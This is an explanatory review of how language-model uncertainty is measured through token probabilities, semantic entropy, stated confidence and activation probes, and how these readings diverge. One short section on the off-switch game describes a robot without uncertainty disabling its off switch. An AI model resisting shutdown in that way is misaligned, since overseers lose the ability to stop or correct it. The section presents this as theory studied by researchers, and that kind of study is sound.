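# Gaps between expressed, internal and acted-upon uncertainty in language models

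## What are the different ways to read a language model's uncertainty?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, so it matters how likely a model is to be wrong. Researchers have four main ways to estimate this. They can look at the probabilities the model gave the tokens in its answer, search the network's internal activity for signs of error, ask the model how sure it is, or watch whether it goes ahead or holds back.

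Different ways of reading a model's uncertainty can disagree about a single answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are 1) Linus Pauling, 2) Michael Sugeno, 3) Kazuo Tanaka and 4) Golden Gate, and the answer key has option 2. Suppose a model picks option 2, with the following invented readings. Its output distribution gives that option a probability of 0.95. A classifier that reads its internal activity puts the chance of a right answer at 0.60. When the experimenter asks how sure it is, the model replies "80%". The experimenter then lets it decline the question without penalty, while penalizing a wrong answer heavily, and it still answers. We can't easily discuss whether the model is "really" 95%, 80% or 60% sure without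 knowing where each number comes from.

### Token probabilities

The last layer of the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all the options j

Token-probability confidence on a multiple-choice question is the probability of the option the model chose. To measure it, the experimenter reads the model's next-token distribution right after the word "Answer:" and considers only the tokens for the options. For example, if the four options have logits of 1.5, 5, 1 and 0, option 2 has a probability of 148.4/156.6, or 0.95.

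Answers with a probability of 0.95 are not necessarily right 95% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of their day tended to be overconfident, and proposed a correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The experimenter picks the T that makes the probabilities best fit the correct answers on a separate set of questions. Kumaran and colleagues did this with 1,000 questions and arrived at T = 4.1 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The same T would lower the 0.95 above to 0.48, so a published "token probability" can differ greatly depending on whether it has been rescaled.

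Dividing the logits by the temperature T never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Kumaran and colleagues say it also preserves the ranking of confidence across questions, but this is guaranteed only with two options. For example, one question's top option might have a probability of 0.60, with three rivals splitting the rest evenly, while another's has 0.58, with a single rival holding nearly all the rest. At T = 2, the 0.60 falls to 0.41 but the 0.58 falls only to 0.54, so the order reverses.

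Even after rescaling, this number is a proxy for the model's uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one internal signal among others and warns against mistaking it for the model's true uncertainty.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

A free-text answer has no single token whose probability can be looked up. One workaround is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) includes this among its methods. However, the geometric mean mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. For example, the probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although they are the same answer.

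Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get round this by working with meanings. They sample several answers to the same question (ten in their main experiments) and sort them into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Then they compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the clusters:

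SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the cluster's share of the total probability, or its share of the samples when the probabilities are unavailable. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If ten answers split seven to three, the entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. Self-consistency, a cruder related measure, is the share of answers in the largest cluster, here 0.7.

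Deciding which answers mean the same thing takes judgement. In one reported case, some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others only the year, and the method flagged a disagreement that hardly mattered. A worse problem is that semantic entropy only detects errors that vary between samples. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples and score zero entropy while being wrong every time. Semantic entropy is also not a probability, so researchers can compare it with a stated "80%" only by checking whether the two measures rise and fall together.

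### Asking the model

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, and it needs no access to the network's internals. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for a score from 0 to 10 and divide it by ten. Kumaran and colleagues show the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer in a fresh run. They then ask it to choose among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

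The model generates the "80%" in such a reply token by token, like the rest of its output, and nothing in that process ensures that it matches the 0.95 probability the model assigned to the answer. Training might have made the two match, but showing this requires evidence.

P(True) is a hybrid of self-report and token probability. It shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True" instead of the model's reply. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that asks the model, yes or no, whether it can answer the question correctly. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classifies P(True) as a token-probability method.

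### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions with known answers, saves the activations h at a chosen layer and token, and labels each of the model's answers right or wrong. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b for which σ(w·h + b) best predicts the labels, where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

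*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses this method on 3,000 trivia questions, fitting a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position and testing it on questions not used for fitting. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also tries a finer label than right or wrong, the share of 50 attempts at the question that succeed. A simple classifier seems to be enough, since a small neural network did no better than a linear probe in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*.

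If a probe is well calibrated, a reading of 0.60 means that about 60% of answers with similar activations are correct. Researchers train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so its accuracy does not show that the rest of the network uses the same information. Probes can also fail on questions unlike those they were trained on, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they moved theirs from one dataset to another.

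### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways that have surprisingly little to do with each other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right: of 100 answers given at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

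ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1.

Eight invented answers, four right and four wrong, show how far the two can part.

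| Answers | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 6–8 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Signal A separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it gives the wrong ones a confidence of 0.85. The gap between its confidence and the actual accuracy is 0.05 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones, an average of 0.45. Anyone who took A's numbers at face value would trust every wrong answer, even though accepting only answers above 0.90 would avoid every mistake. Signal C always gives the overall accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one answer from another, a possibility that Lin and colleagues point out.

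ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The 0.45 assumes bins a tenth wide, and a single bin for everything above 0.8 would give 0.40. Small differences in ECE between studies therefore mean little. Differences within one study are easier to interpret. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated confidence on the same forecasts.

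Both measures compare a signal with the facts. Zhang and colleagues compare two signals with each other, using correlation (whether the signals rise and fall together) and distance (how close their values are). These comparisons don't test accuracy, because two signals can agree closely and both be wrong.

### When to answer

The remaining way to read a model's uncertainty is from its behaviour. A model defers when it chooses not to proceed alone, whether it abstains, asks a question, runs a search or hands the decision to a person. We can infer its degree of confidence from that choice only if we know when deferring is the better option.

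Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use a simple scoring scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

This is at least 0 when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ), which is the decision threshold. With λ = 1 the model should answer if it is at least 50% sure. With λ = 10 it needs 10/11, or 0.909. With λ = 0 it should always guess, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most popular benchmarks grade in just this way. That paper also runs the rule in reverse: to make t the threshold, set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 9 for t = 0.9. (It prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where the formula gives 3.)

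With λ = 10, the expected score from answering the award question is +0.45 at a confidence of 0.95, −1.20 at 0.80, and −3.40 at 0.60. Answering was therefore a sensible choice by the model's token probability but a bad one by its stated confidence and its probe reading.

A model that can defer needs two probability thresholds when deferring carries a penalty and there are two kinds of error. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, study medical diagnosis with separate penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these are 1, 2 and 0.2, and p is the probability of illness. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for calling the patient ill and 2p for calling the patient well. The model minimizes its expected penalty by saying "well" when p is below 0.1, saying "ill" when p is above 0.8, and deferring in between.

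### Belief or threshold?

A single choice reveals only which side of a threshold the model's confidence fell on, and that threshold may not be the one in the instructions. The model that answered at λ = 10 may have been 95% sure and applied the 0.909 threshold, or it may have been 60% sure and ignored the penalty, answering whenever it was more likely right than wrong. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because an overconfident model needs its probabilities corrected while a reckless one needs a change in how it weighs errors. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the general point that a choice depends on both beliefs about the world and preferences over outcomes, and reveals only their combined effect.

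Observing more of a model's choices narrows the estimate of its confidence, but the estimate still depends on how the model interprets the threshold. Suppose a model answers when the instructed threshold is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 and abstains at 0.8. If it follows instructions, its confidence lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If it treats every threshold as 0.1 lower than instructed, its confidence lies between 0.6 and 0.7. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) varies the wording as well as the number. For an agent that maximises its expected payoff, a threshold of 33%, an instruction to count misses double, and a bet at 2:1 odds all call for the same decision, so a model that treats them differently is reacting to the framing.

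Inferring a model's uncertainty from its decisions still requires a scale, which researchers usually take from another reading of its uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues measure confidence from token probabilities when the model has no option to abstain, then use it to fit a logistic curve for the chance of abstaining when the option exists. In its simplest form the curve is σ(β₀ + β₁c), where c is confidence, and the implied threshold is c = −β₀/β₁, where the chance of abstaining is one half. Yamin and colleagues take the model's stated probability as its belief and solve for the costs that would best explain its decisions. Smolin and Wilder infer a hidden degree of belief from many responses at once, but they too anchor it to the probabilities the model reports. If the reading that sets the scale is wrong, the inferred threshold or cost will be wrong too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge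 that the confidence a model states in their own study may not be the confidence behind its decision to answer.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

The differences between these readings matter for whether people can switch a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot that is unsure what a reasonably rational person wants has a reason to let that person stop it, because the person's decision carries information the robot lacks. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot without this uncertainty will disable the switch when the person is prone to error. Applying these results to a language model requires choosing which quantity counts as the robot's uncertainty, and a model with readings of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 offers several candidates. The robot's uncertainty is also about what a person wants rather than about facts such as who won an award,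 and a model could be well calibrated on trivia but still badly overconfident about people's wishes.

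## Does the confidence a model states match its token probabilities?

Suppose a model gives its answer a token probability of 0.95 but states 80% confidence. If such answers are right 80% of the time, the stated confidence is more accurate. Whether the two measures agree is therefore a separate question from whether stated confidence predicts correctness better than token probability.

### Early comparisons

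Researchers became interested in stated confidence because later stages of training can make token probabilities less reliable. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, often has fairly well calibrated token probabilities. Developers then usually train it further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. This makes preferred answers more probable, whether or not their new probabilities match how often they are right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested whether models trained this way are better calibrated when they state their confidence as a number.

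The confidence a model stated was often better calibrated than its probabilities. On 1,000 trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.068, against 0.140 for its probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, both were poorly calibrated (0.389 and 0.451), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the error of the stated confidence to 0.203. GPT-4 showed similar gains. Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its probabilities on science questions (0.265 against 0.216), and the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed.

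Because many of the models were closed, Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities in this comparison from self-consistency over ten sampled answers rather than from logits. Their result shows that stated confidence can beat a rough sampling estimate, but not how it compares with token probabilities.

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence in *Confidence Under the Hood*. They recorded the probability of the option a model chose, then showed the model the question, the options and the answer, presented as another model's, and asked it to choose one of six phrases from "very certain" to "very uncertain". They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two signals rank the questions identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. GPT-4 averaged 0.42 over five datasets. The original GPT-3 and two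 small open models scored near zero, partly because of basic problems such as one small model sometimes replying with several phrases at once.

GPT-4's stated certainty also sometimes differed sharply from its token probability. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", it chose "School" with a probability of 0.99 but stated a certainty of only 0.20. This is arguably sensible, since "School" is clearly the best option on the list, but nobody can be sure where a stranger met a friend. The two numbers may measure slightly different things.

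People more often see uncertainty expressed as a hedge, such as "I think", than as a number. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) sampled 20 further answers to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original as the model's intrinsic confidence. Another model judged, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the answer was to be correct. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between these two numbers, averaged evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its wording always conveys certainty while its intrinsic confidence, averaged this way, is about one half.

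Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges where appropriate, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one dataset, and adding worked examples of good hedging lowered that score to 0.53. The models hedged more when asked, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and still gave inconsistent answers without hedging.

### Thirty models and three measures

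In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models completed eight classification tasks, including grammar, paraphrase and general knowledge, and two tasks with free-text answers. For the classification tasks, the researchers measured association (using correlation), agreement in magnitude (using distance) and calibration.

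Across individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.135. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The results also differed between base models and instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
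| Correlation across individual questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Correlation across averaged settings | 0.26 | about 0 |
| Distance between the two signals | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

A "setting" is one combination of model, task and prompt. The second row compares the average stated confidence in each setting with the average token probability. The small advantage of instruction-tuned models in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but their worse calibration is very unlikely to be.

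A model's stated confidence can be closely associated with its token probabilities even when its answers are often wrong. In a task called Ruin Names, models had to pick the humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name. They did rather badly, but the two measures of confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar a name looked.

For free-text answers, the study compared stated confidence with semantic entropy over five samples. On trivia questions, the instruction-tuned model had a higher correlation than its base model in nine of ten pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was 0.26 for the base model and 0.59 for the instruction-tuned one. On questions about a passage, most correlations were close to zero. The prompts may partly explain the low correlations, because they attached random confidence scores to the example answers.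 A base model that continued the pattern would produce random scores too.

### Why averages agree when single cases don't

Across the settings of both kinds of model, the correlation between average stated confidence and average token probability is 0.48, higher than within either group. Most of this apparent agreement comes from a difference between the groups, because instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on both signals. A line fitted to all the settings therefore slopes upwards, even though the signals are unrelated among the instruction-tuned models.

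Averaging also hides noise. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models answer real Google queries and label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". Across individual questions, the Spearman correlation between these labels and token probability was between 0.22 and 0.37. It rose to between 0.75 and 0.95 when they sorted the questions by token probability, split them into ten equal groups and averaged each group.

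A simple model shows why. Suppose stated confidence follows token probability slightly, with a lot of independent noise on each question, so that the correlation for single questions is r. Averaging n questions with similar token probabilities keeps the trend but divides the variance of the noise by n. The correlation among the averages is then roughly

r(n) = √( n r² / (1 − r² + n r²) )

With r = 0.135 and n = 100, this comes to 0.81. A relationship too weak to help judge one answer can look strong in a chart of averages. Someone deciding whether to check a particular answer needs the correlation for single questions.

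Averaging can't create a trend where there is none. When Ni and colleagues asked one of the GPT-3.5 models to name celebrities' parents, the correlation was 0.13 before grouping and 0.12 after.

### Scores bunched near the top

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". A model's token probabilities may differ a great deal between questions, but if it nearly always states a confidence of 8, 9 or 10, those ratings can't reflect the differences. Instruction tuning can also narrow the range of token probabilities. The average was about 0.88 in the instruction-tuned models and about 0.6 in the base models, so many of the tuned models' answers had probabilities close to 1.

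Successive versions of the same model family fit this explanation. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the scores stated by the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points on the ten-point scale, and the family's average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the spread of scores grew and the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13. A regression over 363 settings also found that more widely spread scores correlated better with the token probabilities in ranking but lay further from them in value.

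This evidence is mostly observational, and model versions differ in many ways besides the spread of their scores. There is also a little experimental support, because when the two worked examples in a prompt had identical confidence scores, the model's own scores varied less and the correlation fell.

Changing the tone of the prompt did not improve the correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities. Opening with praise raised the average stated score from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," also raised the score and lowered the correlation. Telling the model to make its confidence reflect its final-layer probabilities had no significant effect.

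Stated confidence can be useful even when it is a poor signal. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%.

### What instruction tuning changes

A second study from August 2026 compared base models directly with their instruction-tuned versions. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, took three such pairs and three multiple-choice benchmarks. They recorded the answer each model considered most likely, then asked it in a second step for the probability that this answer was correct. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

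| Benchmark | Base: accuracy | Base: stated confidence | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% | 49.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 46.8% | 75.9% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 64.1% | 48.2% | 68.4% | 91.8% |

The average stated confidence is nearly the same on easy and hard benchmarks, both before and after tuning. Tuning raises it from a little under 50% to a little over 90%. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so this shift largely determines how well calibrated the stated confidence is. On ARC-Easy, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.330 to 0.085 because 90% is closer than 49% to the actual accuracy of 82%. On MMLU, it rose from 0.166 to 0.237.

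Tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence in six of the nine comparisons. That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that tuned models were clearly worse on average. The most likely explanation is that most base models in the smaller study stated confidence far below their accuracy, so almost any increase helped. The models in the larger study did worse on their tasks, so an increase could more easily push their stated confidence above their accuracy.

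The calibration of token probabilities got worse after tuning in all nine comparisons, which fits the older findings about RLHF. Their ECE was still lower than that of stated confidence in eight cases and equal in the ninth. The advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence therefore disappears for small open models. Their strongest results came from GPT models, and they used sampled frequencies in place of token probabilities, so either the models or the measure could explain the difference.

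### Training the stated number

Developers can also train stated confidence directly, using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, answer and then state its confidence, with the reward

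reward = correct − (q − correct)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term vanishes when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

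Some proper scoring rules can reward a model more for an answer that is certainly wrong than for one that might be right. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a certainly wrong answer stated at 0% gets 0.

Damani and colleagues tried their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, left the model with an ECE of 0.37. The new reward lowered it to 0.03 at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On six other datasets the improvement was smaller, from 0.46 to 0.21, and the model could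 still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

This training makes the stated number more accurate but doesn't show where it comes from. The reward depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so a model could earn it by learning to give low numbers for questions with missing paragraphs, whatever the probabilities behind its answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that such training changes the confidence digits much more, per token, than ordinary reasoning text, but cautions that this doesn't prove the number is the model's true posterior probability of being right. Settling that would take evidence from the activations.

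One alternative is to train a model's stated confidence to match its own behaviour. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by tuning hedges to reflect how consistent a model's answers are. This aim conflicts with calibration when a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time. Its stated confidence would then be close to 100% if it matched the model's behaviour, but close to 0% if it were calibrated.

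In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train models to state a confidence based on the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, adjusted for how varied the wrong ones are. The target is 0.25 if all ten answers are wrong and identical, and 0 if they are all wrong and different. For Llama-3-8B, this training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.265 to 0.075, compared with 0.098 for a reward based on the logarithmic score. However, the target relies heavily on the answer key, so the low ECE is weak evidence that the model now reports an internal state.

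### Is token probability the right yardstick?

Token probability has weaknesses too, so a mismatch is not always a fault in the stated confidence. Ni and colleagues used token probability, with a cutoff tuned on similar questions, to classify Llama-2's answers as right or wrong, and report 73% accuracy. The model's own labels of "certain" or "uncertain" were 45% accurate. But only 30% of the answers were right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have been 70% accurate, and most of token probability's apparent advantage comes from the cutoff.

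The problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering. Write x for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The probability of the final answer is only P(a | x, r), the probability of that answer given the question and the particular reasoning the model produced. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem ten times and reaches 12 in six attempts and 15 in the other four. Each time, its reasoning has already arrived at the number before it writes the answer, so the answer's probability may be 0.99 in every attempt. If the model answered 12 and stated 60% confidence, that figure would be far from the token probability but would better describe how settled the answer is.

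Damani and colleagues found this kind of inflation in their ordinarily trained model, whose answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on the questions about paragraphs. Those probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the confidence the researchers had specially trained. For a model trained on maths, the AUROC was only 0.52, barely above chance. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning also tends to worsen the ranking in models that process both images and text.

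Using the whole chain of reasoning doesn't solve this by itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, averaged the probability of every token in solutions to maths problems, using eight models and four benchmarks. The resulting confidence had an average ECE of 0.424, against 0.350 for stated confidence. They got a much lower ECE, 0.130, by counting the tokens at which a second model's predictions differed sharply from the first's and lowering the confidence score as that count rose.

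This difficulty largely doesn't affect the classification results in Zhang and colleagues, because their prompts asked for an option and a confidence score with no explanation. But those results come from fairly small open models that answered immediately, so they provide little evidence about larger models that reason first.

For reasoning models, it also matters whether they state their confidence before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, so the two need different training targets. A study that compares confidence stated before the reasoning with a token probability read after it can therefore find a gap even when both are perfectly calibrated.

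## Do a model's activations hold doubt that it does not state?

A model that states 90% confidence in nearly everything may still process its right and wrong answers differently. If so, its activations could contain signs of doubt that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. To look for these signs, researchers train a probe to predict from the activations whether an answer is right, then compare its predictions with the model's stated confidence. The probe usually predicts errors better than the stated confidence does. It is harder to show that the probe has found the model's own doubt rather than just learned to predict its mistakes.

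### Training a model to predict its own errors

Much of this research goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. One measure was P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true. Without worked examples, the values stayed close to 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt made them fairly well calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall, so the models could pick out some of their own mistakes.

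Their other measure, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly before it has proposed an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added a small output layer to predict the label and trained the whole network along with it. P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense, because this training also changed the model's activations.

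The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model usually got right from the rest, measured by AUROC.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the ability carried over from trivia to the other tasks, but calibration often did not. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low values to everything. The model did better when the prompt contained relevant information. A model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame.

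P(IK) could just measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared their P(IK) on questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to each model, but not much.

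Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that such information often needs training to become usable. They trained a probe on a frozen model and compared it with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights so that the activations can change. The frozen probe beat prompting on multiple-choice questions, but good results on the same questions without the options required LoRA. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 20,000, which suggests that the training mostly brings out information the network already has.

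Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much a model could learn from the questions alone. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original right-or-wrong labels, so the model could only learn which kinds of question it tended to get wrong. This model did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers.

### Where the stated number comes from

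*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, produces its stated confidence. The prompt contains, in order, a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating and a final colon. The model then gives its rating. It might compute its confidence at the final colon or earlier, at the line break. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the request cannot affect the activations at the line break.

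The evidence supports this sequence:

1. At around layers 22 to 28, information about the answer passes from the answer's tokens to the line break.
2. The line break's activations store a confidence signal.
3. At around layers 30 to 36, the final colon picks up this signal, and the model turns it into a rating.

Several interventions suggest that activations at the line break influence the model's stated confidence. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence runs and added it to the activations at the line break. This raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

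The researchers also replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, which made the stated confidence fall to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back part of the confidence. In the reverse test, they left the answer's activations unchanged and replaced the line break's activations with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

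The researchers tested whether the line break merely holds a copy of the answer by moving its activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

They then blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question or answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test. Blocking its attention to the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time, but only with a short prompt. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and the signal may have travelled through those instead. The line break is probably the main route in these tests, but not the only one.

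The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line break's activations explained 38%. Intervening on the token just before the answer, whose activations determine the answer's first word, did not change stated confidence. These results help explain why stated confidence and token probability correlate so weakly. Even with the extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

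The line break had a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. But averaging out the line break's activations had no clear effect in Magistral, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information in many places.

### Doubt that the number leaves out

Some of the signal at the line break seems to be missing from the model's stated confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. In a separate run, they showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

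The researchers trained a probe on the line break's activations to predict these yes-or-no verdicts. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.958. Stated confidence and token probabilities together reached 0.715, and token probabilities alone did no better than chance. When the researchers corrupted the answer's activations and then restored the line break's activations, Gemma recovered some of its ability to detect errors, so it uses this signal.

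This is fairly good evidence of doubt that the stated number leaves out, because asking a different question reveals it. Part of the gap may come from the change of prompt, since the model stated its confidence and gave its verdict in separate runs. The probe finds no hidden doubt in the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma accepted, because it correctly predicts acceptance for nearly all of them.

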